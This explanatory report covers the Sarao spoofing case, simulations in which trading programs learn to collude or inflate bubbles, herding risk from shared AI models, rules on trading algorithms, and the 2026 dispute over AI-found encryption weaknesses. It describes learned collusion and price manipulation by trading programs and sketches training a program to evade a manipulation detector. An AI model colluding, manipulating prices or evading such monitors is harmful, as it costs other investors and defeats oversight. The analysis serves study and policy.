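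Sarao used ordinary trading software that was on general sale, according to LaBerta's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), a sworn statement by an FBI agent. The vendor advertised part of it to people who could not program, since they could control it with spreadsheet commands. In June 2009 Sarao asked the vendor for extra features, including one that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. The vendor set up a customised version, and he later asked for the code so that he could make more versions. He had also worked with programmers since late 2008, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016).

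Sarao's main program placed large orders to sell at prices slightly above the market and moved them whenever the market moved, so that almost nobody traded with them. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and expected the price to fall. Sarao could sell before the fall and buy back after it.

The gain each time was small. The E-mini's price moves in steps of 0.25 index points, or $12.50 per contract, so a trader who sells 200 contracts and buys them back one step lower makes $2,500. Sarao switched the program on 3,653 times and made at least $9.7 million from it, about $2,650 each time. Other traders filled all or part of only 90 of the program's 19,888 orders.

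Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted unlawfully making at least $12.9 million with this program and three other techniques. He also admitted misleading regulators by telling them that he placed such orders "rarely". In the civil case, the court ordered him to give up the $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount, and permanently banned him from trading, according to *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) by the CFTC, the American futures regulator. CFTC (2015) had put his total profit from the E-mini at over $40 million in five years, so the spoofing he admitted accounts for roughly a third of it.

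### How much of the flash crash he caused

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes in the flash crash. Sarao's program ran for more than four hours that day. For over two of those hours, its orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book.

The settlement finds that Sarao "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance". The imbalance helped cause a sudden loss of liquidity, meaning that people could no longer trade much without moving the price. That loss, together with other events, contributed to the crash. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Sarao caused it.

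Even the weaker claim is open to dispute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had first blamed a mutual fund's large sell order, placed while investors were worried about European debt. According to Fortune (2016), many people criticised that explanation and the CME contested it. The later finding about Sarao was never tested at trial. He accepted it in a settlement that also barred him from publicly denying it.

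His program's record on other days is better evidence of its effect on the market. The CFTC counted more than 400 trading days on which he used it, and only one had a flash crash, so the program cannot have caused the crash by itself. It may still have contributed on a day when the market was already nervous.

Fortune also reports the authorities' view that rapid responses by other trading programs made the volatility worse. Many of those programs searched the order book for the kind of imbalance that Sarao was faking. His deception was more effective because so many of them reacted similarly.

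### Access to tools and to detectors

Keeping AI research secret would not have stopped Sarao, who used commercial software and paid for help. LaBerta reports that several exchanges questioned him about his cancelled orders in 2009 and 2010, and that he falsely told them he had cancelled the orders by hand. Prosecutors charged him in February 2015, nearly five years after the crash. Acting sooner on the records the exchanges already had would probably have done more good than any limit on what he could read.

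Someone who wanted a similar program today could ask an AI model to write it. This adds little risk from people who could have hired a programmer, and more from those who could not. AI may also make intent harder to prove. Some of the best evidence against Sarao was in his emails to programmers, including one in which he wrote that he wanted to "spoof" the market down. Someone who gets the code from a model on the developer's servers may leave a similar record there, but someone who runs a downloaded model need not reveal their intent to anyone. The exchange would still have a record of the orders. Restricting every model that can write code would be a disproportionate way to prevent spoofing.

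Wide knowledge of what spoofing looks like mostly helps its targets. In February 2009 Sarao worried that other traders would notice a pattern in his orders, "rendering my spoofing pointless". Spoofing depends on other people believing the orders, so an accurate public description makes it harder to do successfully.

Publishing a working detector of market manipulation is risky. Suppose an exchange has a program that gives each trader's orders a suspicion score from 0 to 100, which staff use to decide whom to investigate. A manipulator with a copy could train a trading program by rewarding it for higher profits and lower scores. The exchange could also train such a program and use its evasive orders to improve the detector, but it would have to keep doing so.

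Graded access would suit this case well. An exchange could publish the general method and its error rates while keeping the trained detector and its thresholds private. Few honest people need unlimited use of the detector, and outside researchers could test it under supervision. The public would lose much less from this arrangement than from a restriction on a general-purpose model.

### Programs that learn to hold back

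When traders have the same valuable information, they can make more money by trading less on it. For example, two traders might know that a share selling for $20 is worth $21. Every 100 shares they buy in total raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 each, the competitive result | $20.67 | $111 | $111 |
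| 250 each, as a cartel would | $20.50 | $125 | $125 |
| 375 by the first, 250 by the second | $20.63 | $141 | $94 |

Both programs earn more if they limit their buying, but each can then gain more by buying more than its share. Limiting their buying also leaves the price further from the true value, at the expense of whoever sells to them. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep limiting their buying in this way.

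Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could collude without an agreement. In their simulated market, an asset has a new random value in each period. Two programs know the value and place orders. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, and another group buys when the price is below its usual level and sells when it is above, regardless of news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the noise traders, without knowing who ordered what.

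The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates how much every possible order will earn in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. With 3,100 situations and 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

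At first the programs choose orders at random, but over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate, and each is rewarded only for its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions, continuing until the programs' strategies had not changed for a million periods.

With little noise trading, the programs ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example with the $20 share, each trader would make about $121 instead of $111.

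The researchers then forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program made more money and the other made less. In the next period both traded aggressively and did badly, then moved back towards their usual small orders. This works like a punishment for breaking a cartel, although neither program has any representation of a cartel or even of a rival. Each has learned only that large orders are most profitable after an unusual price and small ones after a normal price. When the researchers removed the previous price from the table, the excess profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that this reaction was sustaining the profit.

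With a lot of noise trading, the programs also earned excess profits, but for a different reason. An error in the way they learned had made both trade too cautiously. When one program was forced to place a large order, the other did not react.

Suppose a bold order earns $10 on average and a cautious one $8, with large random swings around both. After some bad luck, the program's estimate for the bold order drops to $6. It switches to the cautious order, keeps earning about $8, and eventually stops experimenting, so it never corrects the estimate. If good luck had raised the estimate to $14 instead, the program would have kept placing bold orders and the estimate would have fallen back to $10. As a result, only errors that discourage bold trading persist. When both programs make these errors, they both trade cautiously and profit from it. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial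 stupidity".

The programs' profits came from other investors' losses. In the quiet market, each program made about 54 units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. In the noisy market, each program made about the same amount, while those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

### More traders or the same program

Wider access could weaken this kind of collusion by bringing in more competitors. When Dou and colleagues increased the number of programs from two to nine in the quiet market, excess profit shrank once there were at least four, and prices became more accurate. Prices also became more accurate in the noisy market, but they report that the measure of collusion rose, contrary to their theory, so the effect of extra traders there is unclear.

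The effect of newcomers also depends on which programs they use. Both programs in the main experiments had the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues think this similarity helps collusion but is not essential to it, and that it could arise in practice if many traders built on the same underlying model. A hundred new traders would be more likely to reduce the excess profits if they all used different programs than if they bought them from one supplier.

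Better learning methods might remove the collusion that comes from error, because excess profit in noisy markets became small when the programs gave very little weight to each new result. However, programs that could choose how sophisticated to be sometimes settled on simpler methods, because improving one would have led the others to improve too, leaving them all with less profit.

Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and its simulated market differs greatly from a real one. The simulations needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, that is between 230 days and roughly 1,600 years. Real programs can trade much faster or train in simulators, but real markets also change while the programs learn. The researchers cite evidence that pricing algorithms have raised the prices of ordinary products, but they do not show that trading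 programs have learned to collude on a real exchange.

### Whether this is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret and usually wrongful agreement. He counts 322 uses of it and related words in a paper where, according to the abstract, there is no "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues judge collusion by whether traders keep earning more than they would under competition. They acknowledge that their programs do not communicate in the ways competition law traditionally looks for. They also note that legal scholars debate whether a system of rewards and punishments should count as collusion without an explicit agreement.

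Brown's objection is much stronger for the noisy market than for the quiet one. Two programs that trade too cautiously because they learned badly, and that don't react to each other's behaviour, are not colluding in any ordinary sense. Programs that respond to a large order by making everyone's trading less profitable behave much more like a cartel. In both cases, other investors lose the same money whether or not it is called collusion, but the label matters more for deciding who, if anybody, has broken the law.

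### Programs that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs earned their excess profits by trading too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes programs that learned to push prices away from an asset's value. These programs had a planning component, which estimates how an action now will change later opportunities.

The simulated market included trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Where trend-following was strong, the planning programs learned to trade heavily in the same direction, which drew in the trend-followers, and then to close their positions at a profit. They could do this with a rising or falling price. Again, the programs did not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

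The programs learned rules, based on past prices, that let them cooperate despite two obstacles. Once a bubble has formed, each program has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, there is little opportunity to punish a program that doesn't cooperate.

This result makes it harder to separate manipulation from learned collusion. A person who deliberately did the same thing might be committing a crime, but here a program's owner may have asked only for profit. The finding comes from a simulation and depends on there being enough trend-followers to exploit. It is still more worrying than the 2025 result, because the programs made the market less stable as well as less competitive.

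Publishing such work warns exchanges and trend-followers about a danger they might not have expected. It also shows a dishonest firm that the approach can work, which is an idea hazard even if the firm gets no code. Publishing the finding is probably still better than withholding it, because a firm that trains planning programs for profit might arrive at the behaviour without looking for it, and the people who supervise the firm would need to recognise it. The case for releasing trained programs that already manipulate prices is weaker.

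### One signal and many sellers

Trading programs can also do harm together even when none of them gains from it. For example, 1,000 investors might each own 100 shares of the same $20 stock and use a language model to read the news. Each model has a 5% chance of misreading a harmless headline as a reason to sell, and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 1 cent.

| Models in use | Chance that anybody sells | Fall in price |
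|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent models | Almost 100% | About 5 cents |
| Ten independent models, each with 100 users | 40% | 10 cents for each model that errs |
| One shared model | 5% | $1.00 |

The average fall is 5 cents in every row. Sharing a model makes mistakes rarer but much larger for the market as a whole.

A large fall can then set off more selling. If other investors hold 60,000 shares and have programs that sell automatically after a 4% drop, the $1 fall triggers those programs and lowers the price by another 60 cents, while a fall of 5 or 10 cents would not trigger them. These programs sell together because they follow the same rule, even if they don't use the shared model or any AI at all. Replacing one popular model with ten would therefore leave part of the danger in place.

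Similar reactions are not always harmful. If the headline is accurate and the company is in trouble, simultaneous selling quickly brings the price to the right level. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) discusses both the worry about similar strategies and evidence that machine learning makes share prices more informative. The danger is that trading systems will make the same mistake, or keep selling after the price has fallen far enough.

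Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* reports the bank's concern that trading bots could converge on similar strategies and make a downturn or bubble worse. The bank's Financial Policy Committee also warned that such systems might deliberately create crises for profit, according to the OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025). Neither warning is a report of something that has happened.

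### Tests of herding

One experiment compared language models with Q-learning programs in a situation resembling a bank run (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). The programs played investors in a fund who had to decide whether to withdraw their money early. Early withdrawals make sense when the fund's investments are in real trouble. When the investments are sound, early withdrawals put the fund under needless stress, and the researchers measured fragility by the number of these needless withdrawals.

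The Q-learning investors generally coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models accounted for how each investor's best choice depended on the others' choices, but they predicted different outcomes, so their behavior was less coordinated and harder to anticipate. This is some evidence that language models will not always act as a herd, although a simulated fund is far simpler than a market in which thousands of people give the same model the same headline.

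Evidence from real funds is inconclusive on whether AI makes them behave alike. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) used American regulatory filings to compare investment advisers that disclose using AI with those that do not. The estimate was that returns in the disclosing group moved together slightly less, but the margin of error included no difference. In periods of market stress, the group's sales overlapped somewhat more, but those estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

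The results also depended on which funds were classified as AI users. When Meng and Chen had a second language model apply the same rule to the filings, its agreement with the original classification was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the new labels, the returns of funds classified as AI users moved together less than those of other funds, by a statistically significant margin. The study of AI-driven hedge funds mentioned earlier found that their returns moved together more.

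Neither finding shows whether funds share a model. An adviser that mentions AI in a filing may use it only to summarise documents, while another may trade on a model's answers and say little about it. Meng and Chen think a direct test would need confidential records of which model each firm uses, when the firm started using it, which decisions it affects and how often staff overrule it.

Without such records, the effect of wider access depends on what people get access to. If millions of investors follow one company's hosted model, an error or a sudden update can affect all of them on the same day. Open weights let people build different versions, but these may keep the original model's mistakes. Limiting the best model to a few large funds would not necessarily reduce the danger, because those funds could still sell the same shares at the same time, and in much larger amounts.

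## Rules on the use of trading programs rather than on knowledge

Anyone may read how a trading program works, write one and test it on past prices. Financial regulators mostly step in when the program is about to send an order to an exchange, because it can then affect other people's money. India has recently written detailed rules of this kind for private individuals.

### India's rules for retail investors

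Indian institutions could already trade by algorithm, and a growing number of retail investors wanted to do the same. On 4 February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, set out how they could in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), which assigns most of the duties to brokers and exchanges.

An engineer needs nobody's permission to write the five-day mean-reversion program described earlier. To let it trade, she has to connect it to her broker's computers through an API, and the broker may not leave that connection open to every program. It must give her a key of her own, accept the key only from a fixed internet address it has approved, and confirm her identity in two ways, so that it knows whose program sent each order.

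She must also register the program with the exchange, through her broker, if it places more than 10 orders per second, the threshold set by the exchanges (Tiwari, 2025). The threshold applies separately to each exchange or market segment, and a slower program needs no registration, according to *nse issues new compliance norms for retail algo trading*, a guide from the broker Groww. Once the program is registered, her spouse, dependent children and dependent parents may also use it, but nobody else may.

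India's threshold of ten orders a second for registering a trading program is generous. Indian shares trade for six and a quarter hours a day, or 22,500 seconds, so an unregistered program sending nine orders a second could send 202,500 a day. At that rate, the 19,888 orders that Navinder Sarao's main spoofing program placed would have taken about 37 minutes, although his program also moved its orders constantly. The threshold identifies programs fast enough to strain a market but does little to identify dishonest ones, so exchanges still have to watch the orders to catch a slow manipulator.

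A company that sells trading programs faces more checks. SEBI does not regulate these vendors directly, but an exchange must put them on its approved list and the broker must vet them. When a vendor's program trades through the broker's connection, the vendor counts as the broker's agent under the rules. The broker alone handles customers' complaints and monitors the connection for prohibited activity.

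The exchange must approve each program a broker offers and any later change to it. It also issues the program an identifier, which appears on every order the program sends. If the program goes wrong, the exchange can find all its orders and use a "kill switch" to halt that program while the rest of the market keeps trading.

### Programs whose logic is hidden

SEBI distinguishes white-box programs, whose rules users can see and reproduce, from black-box programs, whose rules they can't. A vendor of a black-box program must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the program, and confirm to the exchange that the report exists. If the logic changes, the vendor must register the program again and write a new report.

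This gives vendors a reason to disclose how their programs work. But a customer who sees a trading rule that fits in two sentences can copy it and stop paying, and wider use of the rule may shrink its profit. Many vendors will presumably accept the paperwork rather than disclose.

The requirement to register every change suits a fixed formula much better than modern AI. A reinforcement-learning program that keeps training on new prices changes its strategy every day. A program that uses a hosted language model to read the news may behave differently after the model's developer updates it, and the vendor may not know. The circular does not mention either case. One workable reading would be to register the training method and set firm limits on what the program can order, since daily reports would be impractical.

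The framework also has to protect legitimate trade secrets. SEBI told the exchanges to consider confidentiality agreements and encrypted submissions, so that a retail investor could register a strategy without making it public.

### When the rules took effect

The February circular was due to take effect on 1 August 2025. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) issued implementation standards on 5 May, a month behind the original schedule. SEBI then moved the start to 1 October, and by late September most brokers were asking for more time. SEBI (2025) let the brokers that were ready begin on 1 October and set a series of deadlines for the rest. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The framework has applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

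It is too early to say whether the rules work. The Indian study of traders' profits and losses discussed earlier ends in March 2026, the day before the framework covered all brokers, so it can't measure the effect. Profits would not be the best test anyway, because the rules cannot make a weak strategy profitable. More useful evidence would include how often exchanges used the kill switch, how many customers complained about vendors, and whether the identifiers helped investigators catch manipulators sooner. The delays show that even a market with a central exchange needed more than a year to put such controls in place.

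### American and European rules

The United States relies mainly on brokers to check orders. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must screen their orders before they reach it. The broker has to block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake, and it must control these checks itself. The rule ended a practice in which some fast traders sent orders under a broker's name without any checks by the broker.

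The effectiveness of a rule like this depends on the checks each firm builds. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, switched on faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The following year, in the first case under the rule, the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

European Union law puts more of the duty on the trading firm. Since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has had to tell its national regulator that it does so, test its programs, monitor them while they run, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its orders carry a code identifying the algorithm responsible. The regulator can demand a description of the firm's strategies and the limits it has set. India goes further for retail programs above the speed threshold, because the exchange registers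 each program.

### The dispute over source code

American regulators once sought the power to inspect trading programs as well as the orders they place. In November 2015 the CFTC, which had brought the civil case against Sarao, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. Much of it covered testing and risk limits, but one clause would have required firms to keep their source code, the instructions that programmers write, and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request. Officials would not have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

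Supporters of inspection argued that code now made the decisions a trader used to make. Investigators can ask a person why she sold, but to find out why a program sold, they have to read its code. In a spoofing case, a function that cancels every order just before anyone can accept it would be strong evidence of intent.

Firms objected that the code was their most valuable property and that a leak could ruin them. The fear was reasonable. Goldman Sachs had already lost code to a departing programmer, and the US government had disclosed only months before the proposal that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office. Another objection was that, as a matter of principle, the government should have to justify itself before taking a trade secret. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, opposed the clause on these grounds.

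In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise under which officials would need either a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to demand code. Giancarlo voted against that as well, and took over as acting chairman in January 2017. The agency never adopted the package and withdrew it in 2020. Later that year it instead adopted a few short principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. The CFTC can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm.

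Routine inspection of source code would probably have added little. The code shows what a fixed rule will do, but if a program learned its strategy, most of that strategy is in its weights, which an inspector can't simply read. The exchange's record of orders shows what either kind of program did. When intent is in doubt, investigators can subpoena the code, and they built much of the case against Sarao from his orders and emails.

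### What regulators were discussing in 2026

The Bank of England has grown more worried about AI in markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was testing whether AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, would herd. It rejected lawmakers' charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

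On 30 June Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further, saying in *Agents of change* that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing framework was enough.

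Breeden also raised the idea of an emergency stop that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. American share markets already pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, whatever the cause. A stop aimed only at faulty AI would be harder to build, because someone would have to identify its orders. India's identifiers mark the trading program, not the language model it uses, so 200 programs that rely on the same faulty model would carry 200 different identifiers. Halting them all could also remove willing buyers and deepen the fall.

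The need for these rules is not yet urgent. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives results from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets. Of respondents to the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Another 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, so the 2% figure could rise quickly.

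In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The evidence for collusion still comes from simulations. Hall's committee was more measured later that month. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) calls for traceability, the ability to tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. It says the adequacy of system-wide safeguards will need assessing, which is far from proposing a market-wide stop.

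The FCA doubts that detailed rules can keep pace. "Legislation will never keep up," its chief executive said in June (Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). He wants accountability to stay clear. The FCA receives about a billion rows of data a day, far more than its staff could read, and is exploring using AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its search for market abuse.

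In the United States, the debate is about who is responsible for a retail investor's AI agent. Robinhood, a popular broker, let customers connect AI agents to their accounts on 27 May 2026. It classes the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that on 23 June seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such products. They worried that classing agents this way could let brokers avoid their normal duties to investors, and that similar agents might all make the same trade. India already makes the broker responsible for programs that vendors supply.

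### When control of use is enough

Regulators can leave trading knowledge unrestricted because traders need access to a broker or exchange to use it. Each exchange order comes from a named account, a broker can refuse it, and the exchange keeps a record. Courts can take away the profit and ban the trader. Some of the damage can also be reversed. After the flash crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

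Other uses of powerful knowledge lack some or all of these features.

| Activity | Is the person known? | Who can stop it beforehand? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order on an exchange | Yes | Broker or exchange | Often, with money |
| A trade on a decentralised crypto exchange | Often only by a wallet address | Usually nobody | Rarely |
| A request to a hosted AI model | Usually | The model's developer | Depends on the use |
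| A cyberattack planned with a downloaded model | Often not | Only the target's defences | Sometimes |
| Making a dangerous virus | Often not | Suppliers of materials | No |

A decentralised exchange is a set of programs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. People trade from digital wallets, and one person can create as many wallets as they like. Suppose a trading program detects that somebody is about to buy a token priced at $20.00. The program buys first, which raises the price to $20.10, then sells after the victim has bought at the higher price. Everyone can see the trades afterwards, but there was no broker who could have refused them, and the record may not reveal who owned the wallet. Authorities can still act where people exchange crypto for ordinary money.

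Penalties for misuse work best where rules already define what counts as misuse, and knowing the trader's name does not always help. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a decentralised platform, borrowed against its inflated value and withdrew about $110 million. He publicly defended this as legal. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform.

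A model that someone runs on a private computer is the harder problem. The Bank of England's committee noted in November that open-weight models were becoming more capable and that users could disable their safeguards more easily. If such a model writes a spoofing program, the orders still have to reach an exchange, so the controls on trading still work. If it helps plan a break-in, the first checkpoint may be the victim's own security. If it helps someone make a virus, the last useful checkpoint may be the company that sells the DNA, and that checkpoint works only if the company screens its customers.

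## The dispute over AI research on breaking encryption, December 2026

In early December 2026, AI companies, the US government and academics argued over whether to publish some results in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, and over who should be free to look for more. Unlike a trading order, which has to pass through a broker, a mathematical result can be used without going through an intermediary.

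### What encryption protects and why replacing it is slow

Encryption scrambles information so that only somebody with the right key can read it. It protects online banking, shopping and bill payments. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains that the small padlock in a web browser is a sign that encryption is working. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker.

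Many of these methods depend on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes some searching. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, the search should take an ordinary computer far too long to be useful. RSA, a widely used method, relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar one. A mathematical shortcut for solving one of these problems would weaken every product that depends on it, even if the product's programmers made no mistakes.

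Replacements already exist, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards for this post-quantum cryptography in 2024. The new methods should withstand even a powerful quantum computer, and governments have set deadlines up to 2035 for switching to them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*. The switch takes years because both ends of a connection must support the new method. A bank, for example, cannot turn off the old one until its customers' phones and its suppliers' computers are ready. Many organisations also have no complete list of where they use encryption, and some of it is built into bank cards, cars and factory machines that their owners may have to replace.

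### How the dispute unfolded

Much of what outsiders know about the months before December comes from anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the talks between the companies and the government back to the summer. A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), gives dates for the pauses in research. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, lists the public events of December in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), an essay against the restrictions.

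| 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies tell the government about fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | VandeHei |
| October | Anthropic reportedly puts its cryptography research on hold | Geo News |
| November | Google reportedly brings its own to a standstill | Geo News |
| 30 November | News breaks that OpenAI has paused similar work | Geo News |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption | Grubbs |
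| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Geo News |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish a joint statement | Grubbs |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on such research | Grubbs |
| 8 December | Microsoft's president proposes reserving some code-breaking AI for government, and Anthropic restricts its models | Grubbs |

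Anthropic had published this kind of work as recently as July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because engineers were still choosing new methods and could reject the weak ones.

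The later findings concern encryption methods that people already use. On 2 December the NSA, the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). It called the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be right, since a weakness that nobody can exploit this winter may still endanger messages that must stay secret until 2035.

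Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

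The companies also named no algorithm, so other organisations had to guess how urgent their own case was. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence reading, complains that the companies explained who had made the discoveries but said almost nothing about what they were. Two days later the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

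Outsiders cannot check the findings, but they do not have to rely entirely on the companies' word that the danger is real. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. They have no AI model to promote, so their confirmation is useful evidence that the companies did not invent the danger for publicity.

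### Whether the laboratories stopped

Reports conflict on whether the companies paused their research. Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei reports that the government asked the laboratories to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also asked that any further work be left to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

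OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The instruction could have resulted from a government request, the company's own caution or both.

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic neither announced nor denied a pause. They wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests that some work continues. On 30 November, almost two months into its reported pause, Anthropic also published new results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It may have finished that research earlier, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of work. A company that tests each new model but no longer searches for new attacks could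 reasonably say that it has paused or that it has not.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. According to Grubbs, the agency's position is that it works with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and does not want to slow technological progress. That could be true even if the NSA had asked for a halt to one line of research. The best-supported account is that the NSA asked for some kind of pause and that at least part of the work stopped, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

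### Publishing the findings and continuing the search

People who agree about the December findings can still disagree about future research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, giving others time to assess them and respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a cryptographic method when experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers with nothing to sell would make the same argument.

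Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wants the findings made public. He told the Wall Street Journal that vagueness does not make anyone safer and that other researchers would probably soon repeat the discoveries with less restricted AI, if they had not already. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, agreed that there were signs others could repeat them, but thought temporary secrecy worthwhile because it gives defenders time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises both views in *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026). The two men appear to disagree mainly about what people will do while the findings remain secret, and less about how long that will be.

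The government's proposals deal with the search for new findings. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Ordinary customers would be less able to use AI models to look for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would see any significant findings first.

Reuters could not establish whether the curbs would be formal rules or which agency would enforce them (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

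One reason for the proposals is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work, according to VandeHei, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. Requiring clearances might reduce that risk, but the companies employ experts from all over the world, many of whom could not get them. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

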